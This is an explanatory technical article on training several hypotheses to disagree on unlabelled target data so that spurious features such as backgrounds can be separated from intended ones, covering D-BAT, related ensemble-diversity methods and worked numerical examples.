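# Training hypotheses to disagree on unlabelled data

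## Why labelled data can leave several hypotheses standing

Training hypotheses to disagree on unlabelled data is a machine-learning technique for when the labelled examples fit more than one rule. A developer trains two or more models on the same labels and rewards them for giving different answers on unlabelled inputs. The developer then uses a little extra information, often a handful of new labels, to pick the model that learned the intended rule. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) and *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) proposed versions of the technique in parallel.

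In an example from Lee and colleagues, every cow in the labelled photographs stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. A classifier that uses the animal and one that uses only the ground both get every photograph right. They would give different labels to a cow in a desert, but the collection contains no such photograph.

The labelled photographs are the *source data*, and the unlabelled ones, usually gathered from wherever the classifier will be used, are the *target data*. A *hypothesis* is one trained function from inputs to labels, either a separate network or one output head on a shared network. Here, several hypotheses fit the source data equally well but predict differently on other data. This is called *underspecification*, an idea for which Lee and colleagues cite D'Amour, Heller and colleagues' *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*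 (2020). Grass is a *spurious feature* because it predicts the label in the source data but not where the model will be used. Medical images can also contain spurious features. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain used to treat it, so a classifier trained on them can learn to detect drains and then be less accurate on untreated patients.

Ordinary training has no means of registering the ambiguity. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) picks the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss ℓ over the n labelled examples:

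$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

The animal rule and the background rule both fit every label, so accuracy on the labelled data gives no reason to prefer either. Which rule the model learns depends on the training procedure.

The problem is milder when the source data contains a few exceptions. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *complete* correlation, where the spurious feature predicts every source label, from *incomplete* correlation, where some labelled examples break the pattern. When the correlation is incomplete, a developer can give the exceptions, such as labelled cows on sand, more weight, and much of the earlier work on spurious features consists of ways to do this. These methods don't help under complete correlation, because the source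 data has no exceptions to reweight.

Even an incomplete correlation between the label and a spurious feature can greatly reduce accuracy on examples that break it. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) divides the data into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature (cows on grass, cows on sand and so on). *Worst-group accuracy* is accuracy on the group where the model does worst. In the paper's Waterbirds dataset, 95% of the training birds appear on the background that matches their type. A standard image network scored 97.3% on average on this dataset and 60.0% on its worst group. The network had classified every training photograph correctly, including the rare mismatched ones, so it had fitted those exceptions without learning a rule that covers new ones.

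Methods that use unlabelled target data also depend on how often the rules conflict in that data. Daniels and colleagues call this the *mix rate*: the probability that at least two of the candidate rules give a target input different labels. For two rules C₁ and C₂ and a target distribution p_T,

$$r = P_{x \sim p_T}\left[\,C_1(x) \neq C_2(x)\,\right]$$

If 100 target photographs include 10 cows on sand and 15 camels on grass, r is 0.25. The animal and background rules agree on every target photograph when r = 0 and disagree on every one when r = 1. Some papers instead report a "spurious ratio", which with two rules is one minus the mix rate. The "mix ratio" of Lee and colleagues is a different quantity that describes how far the *source* data break the correlation.

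### The set of near-optimal hypotheses

Lee and colleagues give a definition of "equally good rules". Let F be a set of candidate functions and let L_p(f) be the risk of f, meaning its expected loss on data from the source distribution p. The *ε-optimal set* contains every function whose risk is at most ε:

$$F^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in F : L_p(f) \le \varepsilon \}$$

The animal rule and the background rule both belong to this set, even at ε = 0. Any function in F that classifies some desert photographs by the animal and others by the background also belongs to it, because no source photograph constrains its predictions there.

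Developers normally choose between models by testing them on held-out data, but held-out source photographs do not distinguish between the two rules. A held-out cow from the source distribution stands on grass like all the others, so both rules label it correctly. The argument also holds if the rules are slightly imperfect. Whenever two functions disagree on an input, at least one of them is wrong, so two functions whose risk, measured as error rate, is at most ε can disagree on at most 2ε of source inputs. If ε is 1%, they disagree on at most 2%. More source data would measure each error rate more precisely, but it would not include photographs of camels on grass, on which the rules disagree.

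When the correlation is incomplete, labelled data can rule out a rule that relies on it. A rule that read only the background in Waterbirds would get 5% of source photographs wrong, so it would fall outside the set at ε = 1%. We could detect this with a large enough held-out sample, but a small one may contain too few exceptions to measure the error. Sagawa and colleagues avoided this problem by building validation and test sets in which each type of bird appears equally often on land and water. They warn that tuning on a skewed validation set would probably be harder and noisier.

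The ε-optimal set is far too large to search directly. Lee and colleagues shrink it by taking a finite set D of unlabelled target inputs and treating two functions f and g as the same if f(x) = g(x) for every x in D. Each class of equivalent functions then corresponds to one list of predictions. With two labels and n target photographs, there are at most 2ⁿ such lists. That is still a great many, but two hypotheses can now be compared by their finite lists of predictions instead of over all possible images.

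The drawback is that two hypotheses count as different only if they disagree on D. If every target photograph happened to show a cow on grass or a camel on sand, the animal rule and the background rule would agree on all of D and so belong to the same class, and rewarding disagreement on D could not separate them.

### Simplicity bias

ERM allows any hypothesis that fits the labels, but gradient-trained networks tend to rely on the simplest predictive feature and ignore the others, a tendency called *simplicity bias*. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy from that feature alone, so a feature that needs one piece is simpler than a feature that needs four.

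They then built images by stacking an easy half, a handwritten digit from MNIST, on a hard half, a photograph from CIFAR-10. In one class a zero always accompanies a car, and in the other a one always accompanies a truck. Four standard image networks all reached 100% accuracy on this data. To find out which half the networks relied on, Shah and colleagues randomised one half at a time, so that it no longer carried information about the label. Randomising the digits shuffled the networks' output scores across the two classes, while randomising the photographs changed essentially nothing. The photographs were learnable, though, since one of the four networks reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to classify cars and trucks without the digits.

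The bias can persist even when the simple feature is less predictive. Shah and colleagues trained networks on a synthetic dataset containing one simple feature with 95% predictive power and many complex features with 100%. The networks used only the simple feature and reached about 95% accuracy on fresh data from the same distribution, even though the researchers had searched over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay and kept the networks with the best validation accuracy. A rule based on the complex features would have scored higher on held-out source data, but training never produced a network that used such a rule.

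Training several networks from different random starts usually does little to make them differ, because the data and the bias towards simple features stay the same. Shah and colleagues found that ensembles of independently trained networks still relied exclusively on the simplest feature. Lee and colleagues trained a two-member ensemble on a version of Waterbirds with every exception removed from the source data, and it reached 34.8% worst-group accuracy. Choosing the better network afterwards also helps little if both have learned the same thing. When Lee and colleagues used labelled target photographs to pick the better of two independently trained members, accuracy rose only to 36.0%.

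Independently trained models can also all learn the same mix of features. In a toy problem with three input dimensions, Lee and colleagues found that such models all settled on a roughly equal mix of the three instead of isolating one.

It is less certain how far extreme simplicity bias carries over to ordinary photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic images because the field lacked a general and rigorous definition of a feature, and joined images make the features easy to name. Shah and colleagues hypothesise, but do not show, that the spurious features in real data are the simple ones. The case for rewarding disagreement requires only that independently trained networks often make the same choice and that ERM does not reward them for differing.

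### The benchmarks

Most experiments on disagreement use the same few datasets. In the joined-image sets, the spurious feature is constructed to correlate perfectly with the label. In the original forms of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, the correlation is imperfect. Camelyon17 and Office-Home have no planted spurious feature. Camelyon17 is difficult because the hospital changes, and Office-Home because the picture style changes.

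| Benchmark | Input | Intended label | What misleads the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST–CIFAR | Digit joined to a vehicle photograph | Car or truck | The digit, 0 or 1 |
| MNIST–Fashion-MNIST | Digit joined to a picture of clothing | Type of garment | The digit, 0 or 1 |
| Waterbirds | Bird cut out and pasted on a new background | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land behind the bird |
| CelebA | Celebrity face | Blond or dark hair | Gender |
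| MultiNLI | Pair of sentences | Entailment, contradiction or neither | Negation words such as "never" |
| Camelyon17 | Patch of lymph-node tissue | Tumour or normal | Differences between hospitals |
| Office-Home | Picture of an object, in 65 categories | Category | Differences between art, clip art, product pictures and real-world photographs |

On the joined images, ERM does little or no better than guessing once the digit stops matching the label. Pagliardini and colleagues measured an accuracy of 50.0% on MNIST–CIFAR and 52.9% on MNIST–Fashion-MNIST, where guessing gives 50%.

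The rare groups in the next three datasets are very small. In the versions that Sagawa and colleagues prepared, Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, of which 56 show waterbirds on land. CelebA has 162,770 training images, of which 1,387 show blond men. MultiNLI has 206,175 training sentence pairs, and in 1,521 of them the second sentence follows from the first and contains a negation word. ERM's worst-group accuracy was 41.1% on CelebA, where its average accuracy was 94.8%, and 65.7% on MultiNLI, where its average was 82.5%.

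Camelyon17 is the largest of the image sets. Lee and colleagues report 455,954 labelled source patches and 600,030 unlabelled target patches, the latter from a hospital that is not in the source data. For Office-Home, Pagliardini and colleagues train on both the product and clip-art pictures and test on the real-world photographs.

The suffix "-CC" marks a completely correlated version of a dataset. Lee and colleagues create these versions by removing the minority groups from the source data and using the original validation set, without its labels, as target data. Since the Waterbirds validation set splits each type of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds, the mix rate of Waterbirds-CC is one half.

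The name CelebA-CC refers to different tasks in different papers. Lee and colleagues use four pairs of attributes, such as wavy hair with high cheekbones, while Daniels and colleagues use hair colour with gender. Their scores on it are therefore not comparable. Daniels and colleagues also merge two of the three MultiNLI labels to make the task binary.

Waterbirds and CelebA are still in use. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports worst-group accuracy on both, and also tests on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels. Some of the original labels are evidently wrong, so differences of a point or two on that dataset may not mean much.

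### The common objective

The methods share a recipe. For K hypotheses f₁ to f_K, training minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} L_S(f_i) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{i<j} A_T(f_i, f_j)$$

L_S is the average loss on the source data, the quantity that ERM minimises. A_T measures how much two hypotheses agree on the target data, and the weight α ≥ 0 sets how heavily that agreement is penalised. The formula describes an ordinary ensemble when α is zero. If α is positive, the first term keeps every hypothesis close to the ε-optimal set while the second pushes them towards different predictions on the target data.

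Suppose f₁ has learned the background rule, so it labels a desert cow "camel". f₂ lowers the agreement term by labelling the same photograph "cow", but it must still label every source photograph correctly. It could do both by classifying photographs by the animal, or by learning to tell target photographs from source photographs and reversing f₁'s answer on the target ones. The objective also does not specify which hypothesis is intended. In this example, a single labelled photograph of a cow in a desert would supply that information.

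The methods differ mainly in how they define A_T. D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training), from Pagliardini and colleagues, penalises agreement on every target input. DivDis, from Lee and colleagues, penalises statistical dependence between the hypotheses' predictions. ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), from Daniels and colleagues, rewards confident disagreement on a selected share of the inputs.

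## Deciding whether to reward or penalise disagreement

The common objective penalises agreement on the target data. Many other learning methods instead train hypotheses to agree on unlabelled inputs, which amounts to making α negative. Penalising disagreement makes sense when every hypothesis has enough information to find the intended label, because then a disagreement means that one of them is wrong. If several rules fit the labels and the hypotheses would otherwise all learn the same wrong one, it makes sense to reward disagreement.

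### What an ensemble gains from disagreement

The oldest argument for disagreement concerns *ensembles*, sets of hypotheses whose predictions a developer combines. Krogh and Vedelsby (1995), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, studied hypotheses that predict numbers. If K hypotheses predict f₁ to f_K for an input with true value y, and their average is f̄, then

$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(f_i - y)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(f_i - \bar f)^2$$

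This is the *ambiguity decomposition*. The ensemble's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the average squared deviation of their predictions from the mean prediction f̄, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the ambiguity. We can derive it by writing each fᵢ − y as (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y), squaring, and averaging over the members. The cross terms vanish because deviations from an average sum to zero.

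Suppose the true value is 10 and two hypotheses predict 8 and 12. Each has a squared error of 4 and the spread is also 4, so the ensemble's error is 4 − 4 = 0. If they predict 12 and 14 instead, the average error is 10, the spread is 1 and the ensemble's error is 9. Moving these predictions apart to 11 and 15 raises the spread to 4 but also raises the average error to 13, so the ensemble's error is still 9. *LoMETab* (2026) states that ensemble error falls only when the spread increases by more than the average member error.

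Krogh and Vedelsby wrote "We want the networks to disagree!", but their experiment shows how hard it is to increase disagreement without also increasing the individual networks' errors. They trained five small networks on 200 examples of a square wave, holding out a different 40 from each network to make them differ. The ensemble's error was about the same as when every network saw all 200. In other set-ups, holding out examples raised or lowered the ensemble's error, and they could not say when to expect an improvement.

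The ambiguity term doesn't include the true value y, so a developer can measure the term on unlabelled inputs. Krogh and Vedelsby used it to choose which examples to label. They drew 800 random inputs, labelled the one on which the networks disagreed most, and repeated. The ensemble generalised significantly better than one trained on randomly chosen examples.

Classification with two labels has a similar identity. Let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates of two hypotheses and d the share of inputs on which they disagree. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so

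$$P(\text{both wrong}) = \frac{e_1 + e_2}{2} - \frac{d}{2}$$

If two hypotheses each have an error rate of 0.2 and disagree on 0.4 of inputs, they are never wrong on the same input. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, proves a version of the underlying identity that averages over pairs of hypotheses. The identity holds only for two labels, because with three or more, two hypotheses can disagree and both be wrong.

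Hypotheses that share no errors are most useful when there are at least three of them. In an example from Seldin, each hypothesis errs on a different part of the data, so a majority vote is always right. With only two hypotheses, a disagreement produces a tie, and the developer needs another way to tell which is right.

### Negative correlation learning

*Negative correlation learning* puts the spread into the training loss. Liu and Yao describe it in *Ensemble learning via negative correlation* (1999) as training all the networks at once, with a penalty in each network's loss for errors that correlate with the others'. *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles* (2018) writes the loss as a blend of individual and combined error:

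$$L_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(f_i - y)^2 + \lambda\,(\bar f - y)^2$$

By the ambiguity decomposition, this is the average member error minus λ times the spread. Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, derived the link and showed that the gradient for each prediction is proportional to

$$(f_i - y) - \lambda(f_i - \bar f)$$

When the answer is 10 and the two hypotheses predict 8 and 12, the gradients at λ = 0 are −2 and 2, so training moves both predictions towards 10, as it would if the networks were trained independently. At λ = 1 both gradients are zero because the average is already right, so training leaves each hypothesis wrong by 2.

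The best λ usually balances these effects. *Regularized negative correlation learning for neural network ensembles* shows that setting λ = 1 trains the whole ensemble as a single machine without regularisation, which explains why the ensemble tends to fit noise. Above 1, the weight on individual accuracy becomes negative, and minimising the loss makes the network weights diverge. Brown and colleagues reported results significantly better than those of ensembles of independently trained networks and competitive with those of other standard ensemble methods.

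The original method measures the spread on labelled examples. Chen, Jiang and Yao (2019), in *Semisupervised Negative Correlation Learning*, also applied the correlation term to unlabelled data and reported better performance. Their loss resembles the common objective, but they designed it to improve the average prediction. Improving the average is a good aim when errors fall on both sides of the truth, but it helps little when one hypothesis confidently labels a cow in the desert "cow" and another labels it "camel", because the average favours neither label.

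It is also less clear what to reward in classification. Brown and colleagues noted in 2005 that diversity had no agreed definition for hypotheses that output only class labels. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) proposes that a definition should measure disagreement between members and relate clearly to the ensemble's error. The logarithmic score, which grades predicted probabilities, does have a suitable decomposition. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) cites a generalised decomposition by Wood and colleagues that covers this score and a wider family of losses.

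### Co-training and co-regularisation

Methods that penalise disagreement are also meant for cases where labels are scarce. *Co-training*, which Blum and Mitchell introduced in 1998, applies when each input has two separate descriptions, or *views*. A web page, for example, has the words on the page and the words in links that point to it. A developer trains one classifier per view on a few labelled pages. Each classifier then labels the unlabelled pages it is most confident about, the developer adds these pages to the training data, and the process repeats.

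*Co-regularisation* replaces the exchange of labels with a penalty. If f₁ reads view x⁽¹⁾ and f₂ reads view x⁽²⁾, training minimises

$$L_S(f_1) + L_S(f_2) + \gamma \sum_{x \in D}\left(f_1(x^{(1)}) - f_2(x^{(2)})\right)^2$$

where D is the set of unlabelled inputs and γ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty.

Both methods assume that each view is enough to determine the label. If so, a correct classifier exists for each view, and the two correct classifiers agree on every input. When a pair of classifiers disagrees on an input, at least one of them is wrong, so unlabelled data can rule out pairs that fit the few labelled examples.

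Agreement alone doesn't make a pair correct, however. Rearranging the joint-error identity gives

$$\frac{e_1 + e_2}{2} = P(\text{both wrong}) + \frac{d}{2}$$

A penalty on disagreement reduces the disagreement rate d, but this lowers the average error only if shared mistakes don't increase enough to offset the reduction. Blum and Mitchell's analysis therefore also assumes that the views are independent given the label, which makes shared mistakes rare. If two classifiers each have an error rate of 20% and err independently, they are both wrong on 4% of inputs and disagree on 32%, so most of their mistakes show up as disagreements. If they always made the same mistakes, they would never disagree, even though each would still have an error rate of 20%.

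### Agreement with a perturbed copy

A recent method applies the penalty to a single network. Kim, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Inconsistency-Aware Minimization*, compare a network with a copy whose weights differ slightly. For weights θ, their measure of *local inconsistency* is

$$S_\rho(\theta) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(f(x;\theta)\,\|\,f(x;\theta+\delta)\right)\right]$$

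KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how much one set of predicted probabilities differs from another. The measure is the largest average divergence that any weight change δ of length at most ρ can cause, and computing it requires no labels. Finding the δ that maximises the divergence exactly is impractical, so Kim and colleagues start from a small random change, take a gradient step that increases the divergence and rescale the result to length ρ. One version of their method, IAM-D, adds β times the measure to the training loss, and another, IAM-S, minimises the ordinary loss at the perturbed weights.

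The main comparison is with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains for a labelled loss that stays low under small changes to the weights. On ImageNet, with every image labelled, IAM-D had a test error of 21.36%, against 21.80% for SAM and 22.66% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 with full labels, IAM-D had an error of 3.28% and SAM 3.31%, while an adaptive version of SAM did better than both, at 3.15%.

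The advantage was larger when most images had no label, because SAM can use only the labelled ones. The table gives test error in per cent. Kim and colleagues added their penalty to FixMatch, an established method for learning from partly labelled data.

| Data and number of labels | Ordinary training | SAM | IAM-D | FixMatch | FixMatch with IAM-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 63.82 | 63.91 | 61.77 | 6.26 | 5.30 |
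| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 22.45 | 19.95 | 15.07 | 4.10 | 3.88 |
| CIFAR-100, 2,500 | 68.91 | 69.53 | 66.98 | 32.84 | 28.95 |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 | 45.94 | 43.30 | 40.02 | 22.93 | 21.99 |

The penalty helped in every row, but with 250 labels it reached a useful error rate only when combined with FixMatch. The labelled and unlabelled images in these tests come from the same collection, so the tests don't cover the case where a spurious feature stops predicting the label. A network that classifies animals by the grass could be perfectly stable under small weight changes, and the penalty would then do nothing to make it use the animal instead.

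### Maximum classifier discrepancy

*Maximum classifier discrepancy* uses both signs in turn. Saito, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, put two classifiers on top of one shared feature extractor, the part of the network that turns an image into a list of numbers. *Gotta Adapt 'Em All* (2018) describes the alternating steps:

1. Hold the feature extractor fixed. Train the classifiers to label the source data correctly while making their predictions on the target data as different as possible.
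2. Hold the classifiers fixed. Train the feature extractor to keep the source predictions correct while making the two classifiers agree on the target data.

Disagreement is measured as the absolute difference between the two classifiers' predicted probabilities, averaged over the classes. If one classifier gives "cow" and "camel" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.2 and 0.8, the disagreement is (0.7 + 0.7)/2 = 0.7.

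Saito and colleagues use disagreement to detect target examples that lie far from the source data, and the feature extractor then moves their features closer to those of source examples. The method outperformed others on several image tasks. But the two classifiers end up agreeing, which is the right outcome only if each target example has moved towards source examples with the same intended label. The classifiers would also agree if the features of a cow in a desert moved towards those of camels.

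Pagliardini and colleagues make a related criticism of a group of earlier methods, including work by Saito and colleagues. Researchers had often tested these methods on data where the spurious feature was not fully predictive, and Pagliardini and colleagues report that the methods fail when the feature is fully predictive.

### Testing the choice on cows and camels

Take the earlier set of 100 target photographs, in which 10 cows stand on sand and 15 camels stand on grass. The animal rule gets all of them right and the background rule gets 25 wrong. Two hypotheses that fit the source labels could learn these rules in three combinations:

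| What the two hypotheses use | Source error | Disagreement on target data | Both wrong on target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background and background | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Animal and animal | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Background and animal | 0% | 25% | 0% |

The two matching pairs score the same on both the source labels and a disagreement penalty. If the background is easier to learn, simplicity bias will tend to produce two background classifiers. These already agree on every target photograph, so the penalty does not change them. Krogh and Vedelsby similarly warned that low ambiguity in an ensemble does not necessarily imply low error.

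Co-training could make a classifier less accurate by training it on another classifier's mistakes. Suppose a developer splits each photograph into an animal view and a background view. Either view is enough to label the source data, so co-training's assumption appears to hold, but the background view is not enough to label the target data. The background classifier confidently labels a cow in a desert "camel", and the photograph is added with that label to the animal classifier's training data. With enough such examples, the animal classifier would learn to label some cows "camel".

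Rewarding disagreement favours the mixed pair over both matching ones. Two animal classifiers would be more accurate, but without target labels or other information the developer can't distinguish them from two background classifiers. One hypothesis in the mixed pair classifies every photograph correctly, and a few labels can show which one. Pagliardini and colleagues justify the reward similarly. When the target labels are unknown, they assume the worst case and try to predict labels that are as diverse as possible.

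### Signs that a task is underspecified

A developer can check for underspecification before deciding whether to reward or penalise disagreement. The simplest way is to tabulate the labels against the other attributes the dataset records, such as the hospital, the camera or the type of background, and look for any that match the label in every example. This check will miss attributes that nobody recorded.

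Another check is to train one classifier with the animals masked out and another with the backgrounds masked out. If both are accurate on held-out source data, there are at least two rules for the hypotheses to learn. If only the background classifier is accurate, the animal may be too hard to learn from the available data, and rewarding disagreement is unlikely to fix that.

Developers can also train several ordinary networks from different random starts and compare their predictions on target inputs. If the networks are equally accurate on source data but disagree on target data, that is direct evidence of underspecification. Agreement is much weaker evidence against it, because simplicity bias can lead every network to the same shortcut.

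Disagreement training can itself serve as a limited test of whether more than one rule fits. If the second hypothesis cannot disagree on the target data without losing accuracy on the source data, this suggests that only one rule fits. Successful disagreement proves little, since a flexible network may learn to recognise target photographs and reverse its answers on them.

Rewarding disagreement gains nothing when only one rule fits the labels. On unlabelled inputs from the source distribution, two accurate hypotheses can disagree only rarely. If they are pushed to disagree on 10% of inputs, their average error must be at least 5%. If the inputs come from another distribution but every hypothesis that fits the labels would agree on them, the second hypothesis can differ only by fitting the labels less well. The developer would then train a second hypothesis only to select the one that ERM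 would have found.

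## Rewarding disagreement on every unlabelled input

D-BAT first trains an ordinary hypothesis on the source data, then a second one that fits the same labels but disagrees with the first as often as possible on the unlabelled data. Pagliardini and colleagues derive the method from a bound on how wrong the first hypothesis could be.

### From an unknown error to a rival hypothesis

Suppose f₁ fits the source data and a developer wants to know its error on the target data. Let f_T be the correct labelling of the target data, which the developer doesn't have. Let L_T(f, g) be f's average loss on target inputs when g's answers serve as the labels. The unknown error is L_T(f₁, f_T). If the loss counts errors, L_T(f, g) is the share of target inputs on which f and g disagree.

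Let F_S be the set of hypotheses with the lowest achievable loss on the source data, and F_T the corresponding set for the target data. D-BAT assumes that at least one hypothesis, f*, belongs to both sets. In the example of cows and camels, the animal rule belongs to both. The assumption would fail if llamas were labelled as camels in the target data but not in the source data.

The bound follows in three steps:

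1. Since f* labels the target data correctly, f₁ is wrong exactly where it disagrees with f*. (Strictly, this requires f* to make no errors on the target data, and not merely the fewest possible.)
2. Since f* also fits the source data, it belongs to F_S.
3. The disagreement between f₁ and f* therefore cannot exceed the largest disagreement between f₁ and any member of F_S.

$$L_T(f_1, f_T) = L_T(f_1, f^*) \le \max_{g \in F_S} L_T(f_1, g)$$

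The right-hand side contains no target labels, so a developer can estimate it by searching, among the hypotheses that fit the source data, for the one that disagrees most with f₁ on the target data. This hypothesis becomes f₂. The bound resembles *discrepancy*, a measure from the theory of adapting models to new data, but discrepancy is usually defined as a maximum over all hypotheses. Taking the maximum over only those that fit the source data makes the bound tighter.

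In the earlier set of 100 target photographs, the background rule gets 25 wrong. If the other 75 look just like source photographs, every hypothesis in F_S must label them as f₁ does. Disagreement can then be at most 25%. The animal rule reaches this maximum, so the bound equals the true error.

The bound is much looser if the target photographs come from a different camera. A flexible network could then fit the source data and reverse f₁'s answer on all 100 target photographs, which raises the bound to 100%. With two labels, this network would be right on the 25 photographs that f₁ gets wrong and wrong on the other 75. Maximising disagreement therefore recovers the intended rule only if f₁ is wrong wherever a network that fits the source data can disagree with it.

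Gradient training can't easily enforce membership of F_S, so D-BAT replaces the requirement with a penalty. It also minimises a measure of agreement, A_T, instead of maximising disagreement:

$$\min_{f_2}\; L_S(f_2) + \alpha\, A_T(f_1, f_2)$$

This is the common objective for two hypotheses with f₁ held fixed.

### The agreement loss

For two labels, 0 and 1, let p₁(y) and p₂(y) be the probabilities that f₁ and f₂ give to label y on an unlabelled input. The agreement loss on that input is

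$$A(f_1, f_2) = -\log\left[\,p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\,\right]$$

The term in brackets is the probability that the two labels would differ if we drew one from each hypothesis independently. D-BAT averages the loss over all the unlabelled inputs. If f₁ gives "cow" a probability of 0.9, the loss depends on f₂ as follows:

| f₂'s probability for "cow" | Probability that the labels differ | Loss |
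|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 1.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 | 0.20 |

The logarithm heavily penalises confident agreement. If both hypotheses give "cow" a probability of 0.99, the loss is 3.92. If f₁ gives it 0.5, however, the term in brackets is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69 whatever f₂ predicts, so inputs on which f₁ is completely unsure have no effect on the training of f₂.

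The logarithmic loss is a substitute for the disagreement rate, which changes only when a prediction flips and so has no useful gradient. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) examine whether minimising such substitutes also optimises the quantity they stand for, given unlimited data and an unrestricted model. They note that D-BAT's loss has no such formal guarantee, but they prove one for −log(1 − p₂(y)), where y is the label that f₁ predicts, combined with the usual cross-entropy loss on the source data. With two labels, D-BAT's loss reduces to this expression when f₁ is certain, so their proof covers that case.

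The guarantee concerns only whether training achieves the greatest disagreement that the source data allow. That may be more disagreement than the developer wants, because Daniels and colleagues prove that a pair that has learned the two intended rules minimises D-BAT's loss only at a mix rate of 1.

### Training one hypothesis at a time

D-BAT trains its hypotheses in sequence, as separate networks:

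1. Train f₁ by ERM and freeze it.
2. Start f₂ from random weights. At each step, draw labelled source inputs and unlabelled inputs, add the source loss to α times the agreement loss, and update only f₂.
3. To add another hypothesis, freeze f₂ as well and repeat, averaging the agreement loss over all the earlier hypotheses.

Because the agreement loss is a sum over individual inputs, D-BAT can compute it on small batches.

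Pagliardini and colleagues first derived a version that trains f₁ and f₂ together, but they found that training was unstable and tended to produce more complicated hypotheses. On a toy problem with 2D inputs, sequential training found the simplest boundary and then a different, fairly simple one. Joint training found two apparently more complicated boundaries and missed the simplest one, which is a problem because the simplest rule may be the intended one. Sequential training always keeps the ERM hypothesis in the set.

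With two labels, the averaged loss pushes a third hypothesis towards being unsure, instead of towards a third rule, on inputs where the first two confidently disagree. If f₁ is certain of "cow" and f₂ is certain of "camel", f₃ can't contradict both. If f₃ gives "cow" a probability of q, its average agreement loss is −½ log(1 − q) − ½ log q, which is lowest at q = 0.5.

When there are more than two labels, D-BAT merges them into two groups. One version puts f₁'s most likely label in one group and all the others in the second. Suppose f₁ gives cow, camel and horse probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while f₂ gives them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The groups are "cow" and "not cow", the probability of different answers is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and the loss is 0.42. The other version uses f₂'s most likely label, so the groups are "camel" and "not camel", and the loss is 0.58. Both versions worked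 well in the experiments. The published algorithm uses the f₂ version, which needs slightly less computation for larger sets because it forms the groups once instead of once per pair.

### When the second hypothesis learns the other feature

Pagliardini and colleagues also prove, for a very simple case, that D-BAT makes the second hypothesis use a different feature. Each input has two binary features, c and s, and a binary label y. The theorem assumes that:

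- in the source data, c = s = y always, and the two possible values are equally common;
- f₁ has learned c alone, so it gives label 1 a probability of c;
- the unlabelled distribution is uniform over all combinations of c, s and y that never occur in the source data.

The conclusion is that the hypothesis that minimises the D-BAT objective gives label 1 a probability of s and ignores c.

The proof covers the two kinds of input on which the features conflict. When c = 1 and s = 0, f₁ outputs 1, so f₂ minimises the agreement loss by outputting 0. When c = 0 and s = 1, f₂ minimises it by outputting 1. The source labels determine f₂'s output in the other two cases, and f₂'s output equals s in all four.

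The proof in the appendix doesn't quite match the stated assumptions. Six combinations of c, s and y never occur in the source data, and c and s are equal in two of them, so a third of the unlabelled inputs look exactly like source inputs. The proof leaves these inputs out and gives each kind of conflicting input a weight of one half, as if the mix rate were 1.

We can work out what happens if the matching inputs stay in. When c = s = 0, the source label is 0 and f₁ answers 0, so the source loss pushes f₂ towards 0 while the agreement loss pushes it towards 1. Let q be the probability that f₂ gives to label 1. This input makes up half of the source data and a sixth of the unlabelled data, so f₂ minimises

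$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-q) \;-\; \tfrac{\alpha}{6}\log q$$

The minimum is at q = α/(3 + α). At α = 1, f₂ gives the wrong label a probability of 0.25 instead of 0. It still predicts the right label when α is below 3, so the theorem's conclusion holds for the predicted labels but not for the probabilities.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, prove a related result for straight-line classifiers on points in a square. They assume the first hypothesis has learned the spurious rule. D-BAT's second hypothesis is then the true rule if the spurious and true rules conflict on every unlabelled point, but not if they conflict on only half.

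The theorem also lets f₂ use only c and s, so it doesn't cover the shortcut of telling source inputs from target inputs, which Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

### Accuracy on six datasets

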